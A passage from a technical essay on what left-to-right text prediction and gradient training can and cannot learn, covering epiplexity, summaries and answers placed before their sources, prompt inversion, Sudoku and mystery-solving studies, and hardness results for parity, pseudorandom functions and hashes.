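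This result fits the researchers' explanation, but familiarity with the layout is a simpler one. In the sorting task, the model has to predict what follows a position, as it does in the position-first format. A model trained on the moves-first format had only seen positions at the end of the text, so it had never used one to predict anything. The position-first model's advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which were written as lists of moves and so suited the moves-first model better. Presenting each task in both formats would help to separate familiarity with the layout from a better understanding of chess.

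### Learning methods that the source didn't use

The third result is closest to the argument that predicting text can require more than writing it. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that a model that can predict the murderer's name in a murder mystery must have worked it out from the evidence. The mystery's author may have chosen the murderer first and then written the clues, without solving the case.

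Their clearest experiment uses an artificial version of this. A program makes a random table that gives, for each of eight symbols, the probability of every symbol that could come next. It then uses the table to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The model receives the sequence and the table, with the entries for $h$ of the symbols hidden.

The model can look up each probability if the whole table is visible, but if the table is hidden it has to estimate the probabilities by counting which symbols have followed which so far. When only some entries are hidden, the best predictor uses both methods. A small three-layer transformer learned to use the table first and to infer the missing entries later, and its final loss matched the theoretical minimum for a predictor that does both. The estimated epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than when the table was fully visible or fully hidden.

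The program that produced the sequences never counted anything, so the model learned a method that its source didn't use. This supports the argument's third premise, that prediction can take computation the source never performed. But the source didn't need to count, because it had the table. Any programmer could also have written a program that counts, so the experiment doesn't show that training can produce an ability that people lack.

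The rule 30 experiment with hidden starting bits required a harder inference, and the estimated epiplexity rose with the number of hidden bits. However, the researchers hid at most five bits, which leaves only 32 possible starting rows.

A model that lacks the time to run the short program that generated its data can also learn a longer one instead. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the state of the cellular automaton rule 54 after 64 steps. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others had to write out every fourth row along the way, which is like using a scratchpad whose correct contents are in the training data.

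At low computing budgets, the direct models were better, and their epiplexity rose with more computation. Above a certain budget, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly became better, and the epiplexity of the best program dropped sharply. The researchers think the direct models had learned many separate facts about gliders (patterns that move across the row) and their collisions, while the models that wrote out intermediate rows had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. They infer this from the loss and the estimated program length, not from examining what the models computed.

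If that interpretation is correct, the longer program compensated for too little computation. It contained more structure than the rule that made the data but predicted the result no better than running the rule would, so a program that is more complex than its source isn't necessarily more capable.

Finzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predicting program can be than the generating program, even when the predictor has somewhat more time. Their theorem on high epiplexity shows only that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound is much smaller than their estimates for natural data.

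### Problems with measuring epiplexity

The definition covers every program that runs within the time limit, but the estimates come from particular networks trained in a particular way. A network that learns slowly has a larger area under its loss curve, so a poor choice of learning rate could make the data seem to contain more structure. Finzi and colleagues try to reduce this problem by searching for the model size and training settings that give the smallest total, and argue that the remaining errors are unlikely to reverse large differences between datasets.

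Prequential coding also has a theoretical gap, because it estimates the program's length by subtracting one upper bound from another, and the difference needn't be an upper bound itself. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend the method only for rough comparisons. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) also points out that epiplexity describes only how much structure is available in principle, regardless of how learning happens. A separate theory would have to explain how much of that structure a given training process acquires and what resources that takes.

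Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A model that sees only the simulated prices may have to learn how falling prices force investors to sell, which lowers prices further. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall sharply, because little is left to learn. For a language model that has already read a description of SHA-256 or the rules of chess, the relevant quantity is therefore the structure in the text beyond what the model already knows, which could be much smaller than the text's total epiplexity.

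High epiplexity doesn't guarantee useful learning either, since it measures the amount of structure and not whether a later task needs it. In experiments with 1.3-billion-parameter models, though, favouring data on which the loss was falling quickly gave both higher estimated epiplexity and better results on later tasks than ordinary sampling. But the models saw different texts, so the comparison can't show that higher epiplexity caused the improvement.

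Using the measure to guide training is also difficult. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither coding method naturally gives gradient descent a signal that takes little compute to calculate on each batch. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes faster estimates that use the current loss in place of the final loss, which is unknown until training ends. These let a developer choose data during a run, but they add another approximation to an already indirect estimate.

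## Answers before questions and summaries before sources

Researchers reverse text to study prediction, but much ordinary text is already backwards because its author wrote the top of the page last. A scientist writes the abstract after the paper, and most people type an email reply above the message they are answering. A model reading such a page has to predict the source after seeing what the author derived from it.

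| First on the page | Later on the page | What the first part leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract or headline | Paper or article | Most of the details |
| Answer | Question | Which of many possible questions |
| Email reply | The message it answers | The wording and some of the content |
| Sudoku puzzle | Its solution | Nothing |
| Clues in a mystery | The culprit's name | Nothing, or a choice between suspects |
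| Theorem | Proof | Which proof, and how to write it |
| Integration exercise | Its answer | Only how to write it |

These texts resemble a digest followed by its plaintext, but they are much easier to invert because a reader who does part of the work usually gets part of the benefit. In many of them, the author also did the hard part earlier and did not write it down.

### Summaries

Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, measured how much a summary reveals about its source. In one example, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted a news excerpt about a gray whale's record migration. A one-sentence summary that gave the whale's name, its route and the record lowered the model's total loss on the excerpt from 580 to 482, or by 17%. Giving the model a copy of the excerpt instead lowered the loss to 52, so the summary achieved 19% of the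 copy's reduction. Across 100 news articles with human-written summaries, that share never rose above 40%.

Even these figures probably overstate how much the summaries help. GPT-2 processed each sentence of the article without the earlier ones, so it could get the whale's name only from the summary.

Most of the remaining loss comes from missing information. The excerpt gives the distance as nearly 14,000 miles and the previous record as 10,190, and no amount of thought could recover those numbers from the summary. Sometimes a summary does determine a detail. Suppose an abstract reports that ten students scored 713 points in total, and a table further down lists their scores. The first nine scores stay uncertain, though less so as the remaining total shrinks, but the predictor can find the tenth by subtraction, which is no harder than the addition that produced the total.

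The abstract can be harder to predict than anything after it. To predict the main finding from the title, a model would have to forecast the result of an experiment. The scientist learned that result by running the experiment, without ever having forecast it with any certainty.

### Answers before questions

If a quiz asks for 118 + 211, the answer, 329, adds no entropy. If the answer comes first, and the reader knows the question adds two positive whole numbers, there are 328 possible questions, so the question carries 8.4 bits of entropy if they are equally likely. No computation can remove those bits. Once the first number appears, one subtraction gives the second.

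Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, used 3,443 question-and-answer pairs to test how well 16 language models answered questions and wrote questions for given answers. Any valid question counted, so the second task tested production rather than prediction of the original question. When the answers were whole numbers, the models were much worse at writing questions than at answering them, by more than 80 percentage points for some. When the answers were names or other text, they were slightly better at writing questions in 31 of 32 comparisons. *Generating Self-Contained and Summary-Centric Question Answer Pairs via Differentiable Reward Imitation Learning*, a 2021 paper on news articles, found that programs produced better-matched pairs when they wrote the answer first.

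The failures with numbers don't reflect a hard inversion. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a question with the answer 488, it wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" and then correctly answered 77. "What is 487 plus 1?" would have been valid. Many of the invalid questions needed several steps of arithmetic, and a model that starts writing such a question before working out the answer will usually miss the target. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step first helped little, so the lack of a scratchpad can't be the whole explanation.

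In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained forward and backward models of 2 and 8 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens and compared them on multiple-choice tests. The forward model chose the option that was most probable given the question, and the backward model chose the option that made the question most probable. The backward models did better on 4 of 11 tests, although their training loss was 2.1 to 2.4% higher. At 8 billion parameters, the backward model scored 31.7% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the forward model scored 25.0%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the backward model scored 49.2% and the forward model 71.6%.

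Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A forward model gives an option a low score if its wording is unusual, even when its meaning is right. The backward model scores the words of the question, which are the same for every option, so this problem doesn't arise.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models only on multiplications of numbers with up to four digits, to separate missing information from missing computation. An ideal predictor given the product has 1.49 nats of uncertainty about the two factors, because many products have several factor pairs, but it has almost none if it is also given one factor. The forward model picked the right product from four options 99.8% of the time. The backward model was right 59.7% of the time when it scored both factors, and only 60.9% when it was given one factor and scored the other.

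The researchers take the last figure as evidence that computation matters as well as information. That conclusion is shaky, because each wrong option differed from the true product by one digit. Dividing 158,096 by 82 gives 1,928, and dividing 158,036 by 82 gives about 1,927.3. A model that had learned approximate division could give nearly the same factor for both products, which would make the right product hard to identify.

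### Recovering a prompt from a reply

Researchers can get as many pairs of messages and replies as they want from chatbot conversations. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to work out a prompt from a single reply. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a small chatbot, write a passage of up to 256 tokens starting from each token in its vocabulary. They then reversed these passages and trained a new model of the same size on them from scratch. Finally, they trained it further on 400 real prompts with their replies and tested it on 100 others.

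The new model scored 65 out of 100 for exact wording and 86 for similarity of meaning. On replies from Llama-2 7B, a larger chatbot with a different vocabulary, an inverse model of the same kind scored only 17 for wording but 84 for meaning. A reply about the health benefits of chocolate reveals the topic of its prompt, though many prompts could have produced that reply. When Suhail and colleagues sampled several prompts for one reply, the chatbot gave similar replies to all of them.

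Some of the difficulty therefore comes from missing information, and researchers can reduce it by using more of the chatbot's output. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) used the chatbot's next-token probabilities from several steps of a reply. In one test, they recovered 60% of hidden prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

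In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) treated recovering a model's input as a search. With access to the model's parameters and next-token scores, their program recovered natural inputs of up to 17 tokens with no false matches. Input length and vocabulary size affected the difficulty more than model size did. The search can improve a guess gradually because a nearly correct prompt tends to produce nearly correct scores. This wouldn't work for a hash, because a nearly correct plaintext produces an unrelated digest.

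Predicting a prompt from a reply requires an inference that neither the person who wrote the prompt nor the chatbot that answered it made. People make the same kind of inference when they overhear one side of a phone call.

### Sudoku

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9-by-9 grid with some digits missing, which the solver fills in so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit once. There are about $6.67 \times 10^{21}$ complete grids, so a grid picked at random has 72.5 bits of entropy. A common way to make a puzzle is to start with a complete grid and delete digits for as long as the solution stays unique. The remaining digits then contain all 72.5 bits, so the solution printed underneath adds no information and is hard to predict only for a reader that hasn't done the computation needed to find it.

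If 51 cells of a Sudoku are empty and a model gives each digit the same probability, its loss on them is about 162 bits. Suppose it rules out the digits already in each cell's row, column and box, leaving an average of three candidates per cell. Its loss falls by half, to about 81 bits. The model can then fill any cell with only one candidate left, which narrows down the candidates for other cells.

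Shah, Dikkala and colleagues trained transformers on 1.9 million puzzles in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024). When the solutions listed the cells row by row from the top left, the model got 58.6% of the empty cells right but solved only 7.2% of the puzzles. It had to fill the first empty cell in a single pass, even if a person would have left that cell until last.

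The researchers then trained a model on the same kind of solutions, written in the order in which a solving program had filled the cells. This model solved 87.2% of the puzzles, and 94.2% when it kept five partial solutions at once. When it was given the solving program's choice of which cell to fill next, it got 99.0% of the cells right, so choosing the cell was the harder part. The training data contained the order of the program's results but not its reasoning.

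Later work with other kinds of model also found that order matters. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) uses a billion-parameter model that can fill cells in any order. The model solved 76.6% of puzzles when it filled the cells in an order like a person's, and 91.8% when it used an order it had learned, which started with the cells that were already certain. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) reports that following a solver's order also speeds up training.

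The maker of a Sudoku knows the solution from the start, but the maker's program normally still has to solve the puzzle to check that the solution is unique, often after each number is deleted. Producing the puzzle therefore included solving it, though the printed page doesn't show the steps. Larger grids could in principle be much harder, because deciding whether an $n \times n$ Sudoku has a solution is NP-complete, but newspapers print puzzles that people can finish in one sitting.

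### Mysteries

Frermann, Cohen and Lapata (2017), in *Whodunnit?*, recorded how viewers work out the culprit in a mystery. Three people watched 39 episodes of the television series *CSI*. Each episode paused every three minutes so that they could mark the lines of the script they thought mentioned the culprit. On average, they first marked a true mention at sentence 423, in cases averaging 689 sentences. Some viewers were cautious, while one announced a solution about six times per episode.

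In the last tenth of a *CSI* episode, 85% of the lines that viewers marked mentioned the culprit, compared with 60% for a small neural network trained on other episodes. The network guessed earlier, but its guesses kept changing. In an episode where the death was a suicide, the viewer stopped marking lines after about two thirds of the script, while the network kept marking lines as mentioning a culprit until the end. It had apparently learned how *CSI* episodes usually go, which lowers the loss on most of them without solving the case.

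The cases had 20 characters on average. If each character were equally likely to be the culprit, the culprit's name would have 4.3 bits of entropy, and a reader who had narrowed it down to two would have 1 bit of uncertainty left. In a fair puzzle the clues remove that last bit, but an author can also leave two suspects equally plausible and pick one in the final chapter.

High scores on published mysteries don't show that a model can solve them. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) had models read mystery novels and stories in the public domain and name the culprit. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), GPT-4o named the right culprit in 84% of them, and did so only 1 to 3% less often when Gupta changed the characters' names. But *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) notes that models may have seen the plots and endings in training, and that a correct name doesn't show which clues led to it. The models also read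 the full texts, in which the detective usually explains the solution.

That explanation is evidence that the author did the reasoning. Authors plan how the clues lead to the culprit, even though they start from the culprit. If the explanation comes before the name, a predictor only has to follow it to predict the name.

### Proofs and exercises

Mathematicians usually have at least the idea of a proof before they publish a theorem, but the theorem comes first on the page, so a predictor has to predict the proof from the theorem. Part of the difficulty is not knowing which proof the author chose. Pythagoras's theorem has hundreds of proofs, and if 300 were equally likely, a predictor would need 8.2 bits to identify the right one, plus more for the wording. For a new theorem, the main difficulty is finding any proof. The mathematician did that work, perhaps over years, and left out the failed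 attempts.

A conclusion can also come before its reason within a single sentence. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) gives the example of a text stating that a space "is compact, by Tychonoff's theorem". The author thought of the theorem before writing "compact", but a model has to predict "compact" before the theorem appears. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web text as a compressed record of its authors' thinking, and trains models to write out the missing thoughts and learn from them.

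A teacher can write an exercise without having to solve it by starting from the answer. For an integration problem, the teacher can pick $\sin(x^2)$, differentiate it, and ask the class to integrate $2x\cos(x^2)$. Differentiation is routine, while integration has no method that always gives an answer in familiar functions. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) used 40 million problems made this way to train a transformer to predict the original function from its derivative. On new problems of the same kind, the transformer's first answer was right 98.4% of the time. Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program, solved 84.0% of a sample of 500 of these problems, with a limit of 30 seconds each.

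The program that wrote these problems never integrated anything, so the model learned an ability that its source hadn't used. It also did better than standard software on these problems. Gradient descent could teach the model to integrate because differentiation leaves much of the original function visible. For example, the derivative of $\sin(x^2)$ is $2x\cos(x^2)$, which still contains the $x^2$. A wrong guess such as $2\sin(x^2)$ has a derivative exactly twice too large, which shows how to correct it.

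The ability was narrower than that score suggests. When Lample and Charton picked random functions and had a computer algebra program integrate them, the same model solved only 27.5%, even with fifty attempts at each. Problems made by differentiation tend to be long with short answers, and the model had learned that pattern. After training on problems made in other ways as well, it solved 94.3%, but some of the extra data came from a program that could already integrate. *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) warns of a related risk, that a model trained on problems built from their solutions may learn only to undo the procedure that generated them.

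*FISolver* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern for first integrals, which are quantities that stay constant while a system changes, as energy does in a frictionless pendulum. The team picked the constant quantity first, derived equations that conserve it, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recover the quantity from the equations. Given 70 attempts per problem, each checked by differentiation, the model solved 63.7% of a hard test set, while Mathematica solved 23.3%. Another test used problems that a specialised program had solved in the forward direction. A version of the model trained on 340,000 synthetic examples resembling those problems solved 28.4% of them.

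## What gradient training can and cannot learn

A transformer can learn to integrate from problems that a program generated by differentiating functions, partly because a nearly correct answer has a nearly correct derivative. Many computations have no similar property that makes them easier to learn. A trained model can lack an ability because no network of its size could compute the answer, because no efficient method could find the right network from examples, or because gradient descent doesn't find it. The theorems on left-to-right prediction concern answers that no efficient model can compute, but a function that a small network could easily compute may also be impossible to learn.

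| Task | Can a small network compute it? | Can an efficient method learn it from examples? | Does gradient descent learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether three particular bits are all 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a large, unknown set of bits contains an odd number of 1s | Yes | Yes | Not with ordinary networks |
| The same, with some wrong labels | Yes | No known method | Not with ordinary networks |
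| A pseudorandom function with a hidden key | Yes | No, if it is secure | No, if it is secure |
| Recovering a long random text from its SHA-256 digest | No known way | No known method | No known case |

### Functions that no efficient method can learn

Servedio surveys a definition of learning from examples that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learning algorithm receives random inputs, each labelled with the output of an unknown function from a known class. With high probability, it must produce a program that predicts the labels of new inputs with few errors. Any efficient program is allowed, including a neural network.

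There are usually enough examples to learn from, but finding a function that fits them could take impossibly long. Suppose a million bits are enough to describe the unknown function, so there are at most $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. If a candidate is wrong on more than 1% of inputs, each random example has at least a 1% chance of ruling it out, so 70 million examples will almost certainly rule out every such candidate. If P = NP, searching for a candidate that fits would be efficient, so theorems that rule out every efficient learner need an unproved assumption.

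Valiant pointed to pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers had just invented. A family of these has one function for each secret key, and anyone with the key can compute its function quickly. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the function from a table of random bits, even if the test can query the function on chosen inputs. One candidate function hashes the key followed by the input and outputs the first bit of the result.

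An efficient learner would break such a function. Suppose that it reaches 60% accuracy, and that we want to know whether a black box contains a pseudorandom function or random bits:

1. Ask the box for its outputs on random inputs, and train the learner on them.
2. Use the trained program to predict the box's outputs on 1,000 new inputs.
3. If more than 550 predictions are right, conclude that the function is pseudorandom.

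If the box contains random bits, the examples give no information about the new outputs, and the program gets more than 550 right less than once in a thousand tries. If the box contains the pseudorandom function, the program almost always gets more than 550 right. The program can therefore tell the two apart, which no efficient program can do if the function is secure. So no efficient learner can predict a secure pseudorandom function noticeably better than chance, although anyone with the key could build a small network that computes it. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do.

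Michael Kearns and Valiant later used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. In one version of RSA, encryption cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by $N$, the product of two secret primes. With $N = 55$, 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. An eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages and pair each result with its original, such as 8 with 2 and 27 with 3. These pairs are labelled examples of decryption, so an efficient learner could use them to break the system.

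Decryption remains hard to learn even when most of the computation is done in advance. With $N = 55$, decrypting 8 means raising it to the 27th power and taking the remainder after dividing by 55. Kearns and Valiant extended the input to include the remainders from repeated squaring, which for 8 gives 8, 9, 26, 16 and 36. Since $27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16$, the decrypter only has to multiply 8, 9, 16 and 36 and take the remainder, which is 2. Anyone can calculate the squares, so including them doesn't help an eavesdropper, but it makes the remaining function much simpler. Using such techniques, Kearns and Valiant showed that even short logical formulas and finite automata, machines with a limited number of states, are hard to learn if problems such as factoring are hard.

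Michael Kharitonov obtained similar results in 1993 from pseudorandom generators. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold then showed that, if factoring is hard, circuits with five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions. A single artificial neuron can act as a majority gate, which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. These five-layer circuits would then be hard to learn, even when the inputs are uniformly random or the learner can choose them.

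Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended hardness results to networks with a single hidden layer, after earlier work had covered three and then two. The inputs are normally distributed numbers, and the labels are the network's outputs plus a little random noise. If the hidden layer is wide enough, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than always guessing the average output, unless a quantum computer can efficiently approximate the length of the shortest vector in any lattice. This condition concerns lattices in general, whereas the quantum algorithm Anthropic shared in November 2026 works on structured ones. Very fragile algorithms might still succeed if the noise is exponentially small.

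### Labels at every token

A language model gets feedback at every token, which might seem to make learning easier. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) tests this idea with even richer feedback. At every point in a string, the learner sees which next symbols could still lead to a valid string and whether the string so far is valid.

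Labels that show which symbols can come next can help a lot. If the rule is that certain bits must have certain values, one valid string reveals the whole rule, because the labels show where only one symbol is possible. But Bhattamishra and colleagues also show how to make nearly all the labels useless. They take a hard-to-learn function $A$ with $N$-bit inputs and define a language of strings with $N + 1$ bits. A string that ends in 1 is always valid, and one that ends in 0 is valid only if $A$ outputs 1 on the first $N$ bits.

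Before the last bit, both symbols are always possible, so the labels carry no information. At the last bit, 1 is always possible, and whether 0 is possible depends on $A$. A program that predicts the labels therefore also predicts $A$, so the problem is still cryptographically hard, including for neural networks. The researchers argued in a 2023 workshop paper that efficient learning was possible here, but they now retract that claim. An ordinary language model has even less information, because its training data include only the symbol that came next.

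### Why parity gives gradient descent almost nothing to follow

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Suppose each example is a random string of 30 bits, labelled with the parity of a secret subset of its bits. There are $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible subsets.

If the secret subset is bits 1, 3 and 4, a learner that guesses bits 1 and 3 has two of the three bits but answers correctly only when bit 4 is 0, which is half the time. Adding bit 2 to the correct subset also gives 50% accuracy, and so does any other wrong guess. This is because two different parities disagree whenever the bits that belong to only one of the subsets contain an odd number of 1s, which happens exactly half the time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that the learner can't use accuracy to work out which of its bits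 are correct unless it has found the whole subset.

Using a wrong guess also increases the loss, even if only one bit of the guess is wrong. If a model gives 60% probability to the label that its wrong guess predicts, its loss averages 1.03 bits, compared with 1 bit if it gave each label 50%.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the gradient depends on the secret subset. Write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $p(x)$ be the network's output, $h(x)$ the correct label and $w$ the parameters. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(p - h)^2$, the gradient is

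$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(x)\,\nabla_w p(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[h(x)\,\nabla_w p(x)\right].$$

Only the second term depends on the secret. It measures the correlation between the correct parity and the way the output changes with the parameters. With $d$ bits there are $2^d$ parities, and they are all uncorrelated with each other. The squares of their correlations with $\nabla_w p$ therefore add up to at most $G^2$, the average squared length of $\nabla_w p$. For a randomly chosen secret,

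$$\text{variance of the gradient} \le \frac{G^2}{2^d}.$$

With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically at most $G/2^{15}$, or about 0.003% of $G$. If the training program estimates the gradient from $m$ examples, the random error is around $G/\sqrt{m}$, so it takes about a billion examples for that part to exceed the error. With 100 bits, it takes about $10^{30}$. A deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem unless its output is so sensitive to its parameters that $G$ becomes enormous.

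Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer that was large enough to compute any of the parities. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as they added input bits, and at around 30 bits it did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

Gaussian elimination solves the same problem in a fraction of a second. Each example gives one equation about which bits belong to the secret subset, and 40 random examples are almost always enough to identify a subset of 30 bits. The method fails if some labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict each other. The fastest known algorithm for this version of the problem, called noisy parity, takes nearly exponential time.

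Gaussian elimination works with individual examples, while gradient descent mostly works with averages. Kearns studied this difference using "statistical query" algorithms, which can obtain the average of any quantity over the examples, but only with a small error. These algorithms can't efficiently learn parities, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption. The result also applies to gradient descent if each gradient contains a small error.

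### Fixed parities and less random inputs

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out two weaknesses in the statistical-query theorem as an explanation of what happens in practice. The theorem lets an adversary choose the small errors, and it shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity. But networks also have trouble with the parity of all the input bits, where there is no secret subset to find.

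Shoshani and Shamir prove that an ordinary network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of $k$ bits with $k + 1$ hidden units, but that gradient descent with random noise doesn't find such a network. The correlation between the trained network's output and the parity almost certainly stays below $e^{-k/18}$ unless the training time or another setting is exponentially large in $k$. For nearly all parameter values, the gradient is so small that training amounts to a random walk.

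This theorem is informative only for large parities. With 30 bits, its upper limit on the chance of an exception exceeds 100% after four training steps, so it doesn't explain why the 2017 experiment failed at that size. It also applies only to networks with one hidden layer, trained with a simplified loss.

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) extends the variance argument to functions for which one output reveals almost nothing about another. An important example is Learning with Errors, a problem behind much lattice cryptography. Each label is computed by adding up the input numbers with secret weights, adding a little noise, and taking the remainder after division by some number $q$. If the inputs are uniformly random, the variance of the gradient is about $10^{-800}$ at the sizes used in practice.

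The bound also depends on how varied the inputs are. It is much weaker when they come from a small range of numbers, so the gradient could carry more information. Several recent attacks preprocess their data to obtain such inputs. The weaker bound may explain why this helps, and Takhanov's experiments with secrets consisting mostly of zeros support that explanation. A weaker bound doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, but it shows that whether a function can be learned may depend on the kind of input.

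### Gradual learning needs partial progress

Gradient descent can learn a computation gradually only if partial versions of it lower the loss. The reduction can be small, but it must be large enough to distinguish from the random errors in training.

Barak and colleagues studied a case where the improvement is just large enough for gradient training to work. They trained networks to compute the parity of two, three or four bits hidden among up to 30 input bits. Many kinds of network learned to do this within 100,000 steps. The loss usually barely changed for a long period, then dropped suddenly. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, with a larger exponent when there were more hidden bits.

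The networks found the secret bits gradually, not by a lucky guess. The gradient on a neuron's weight for one input bit depends on how strongly the neuron correlates with the secret parity combined with that bit. This combination has one fewer bit than the secret parity if the input bit belongs to the secret set, because the bit cancels, and one more if it doesn't. An ordinary neuron usually correlates more strongly with smaller parities, so the weights for the correct bits get slightly larger updates. These weights grow for thousands of steps before the loss visibly changes, so a model can be learning even while its loss curve is flat.

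The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of secret bits grows. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary networks need at least about $d^{k-1}$ steps to learn a parity of $k$ bits out of $d$. With 1,000 input bits, that is a thousand steps for two secret bits, a million for three and $10^{27}$ for ten.

Some complicated functions are much easier to learn because they contain simpler ones. If a label depends partly on bit 1, partly on the parity of bits 1 and 2, and partly on the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, a network can use each part it learns to help it learn the next. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) describes this "staircase" property and notes that functions without it can take far more updates to learn.

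Gradient descent can stall even without bad local minima. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that can compute parity. They prove that these networks have no bad local minima under a mild condition on the size of the parameters. But the loss is extremely flat at the point where the network assigns equal probability to both answers. With 64 input bits, a move of length 0.1 from that point lowers the loss by at most $10^{-33}$ times a constant. A path to lower loss exists, but its slope is too slight for gradient descent to follow in a reasonable time.

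The Möbius function from number theory is 0 if a number is divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise it is 1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12 gives 0, 6 gives 1 and 30 gives −1. A model can make partial progress on predicting the zeros, but seemingly not on predicting the signs. For example, knowing that a number is even helps predict the zeros, because half of all even numbers are divisible by 4. Transformers trained on remainders after division by many primes learned to predict the zeros better than chance, but struggled to do the same for the signs.

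*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) proves that noisy gradient descent with standard fully connected networks can't efficiently learn the function from such remainders or from a number's digits. The theorem doesn't cover transformers with learned token representations, although Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too.

Hash functions are designed so that learning part of the computation doesn't help predict the output. SHA-256 processes each block of text in 64 rounds, and as far as anyone knows, a network that had learned only the first 32 would predict the digest no better than chance.

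### What these results don't rule out

Valiant's definition requires a learner to succeed on every distribution of inputs, even one that no efficient process could generate. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of functions that requires exponentially many examples under that definition, but can be learned efficiently if an efficient process generates the inputs. This looser requirement fits text better, because people and programs can generate text efficiently. Pseudorandom functions remain hard to learn under it, because they are hard even on uniformly random inputs, which can be generated efficiently.

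The fact that some data is hard to learn also doesn't imply that human data is. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that their proof allows the examples to come from any efficient process, including one that uses a cryptographic hash. The same proof would show that networks can't learn to classify photographs, but they already do this well. This objection is right, but hashes are still hard to learn.

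**Specially built networks.** Shoshani and Shamir acknowledge that gradient descent can learn any parity if someone designs the network and its starting parameters to carry out Gaussian elimination. The gradient on a single example can reveal that example and its label. The network stores these and solves the resulting equations. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) also notes that an algorithm can reconstruct a parity from gradients on individual random inputs. Ordinary transformers start from random parameters, so we can infer little from this about how they learn.

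**Intermediate steps.** A text that prints a running parity after each bit makes the task easy, because each new value depends only on the previous value and one more bit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a similar idea with groups of images, each showing a sloping line. The network had to predict whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. It learned much faster when it was also given the slope of each line than when it was trained only on the final answer. With only the final answer, it made no progress on larger groups, even with eight times as many training steps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes a more general case, in which written reasoning makes it easy to learn a function that is cryptographically hard to learn from inputs and outputs alone.

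The steps have to be in the text, though. A program that prints a digest before its phrase could also print every step of the hash, but it can't print steps for recovering the phrase from the digest because it never performs them.

A pseudorandom function is hard to learn because its key is secret, but SHA-256 has no key, and its full description is public. Guerzhoy points out that a model can probably learn to carry out an algorithm if its training data contains code for it. A model that has learned to follow code could work through SHA-256 in a scratchpad without having seen any digests. Computing the hash in one forward pass is harder, because the network's layers would have to carry out all 64 rounds, and predicting the text of the code doesn't directly train them to do that.

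## Neural networks trained on hashes, ciphers and pseudorandom numbers

Researchers have trained networks on the output of hashes, ciphers and random-number generators. Hashes and ciphers repeat a short mixing step many times, and the experiments mostly use versions that repeat it only a few times. Networks have learned to detect traces of structure in weakened ciphers and to predict small generators almost perfectly. Nobody has reported a trained network that inverts a full-strength hash.

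### Why researchers remove rounds

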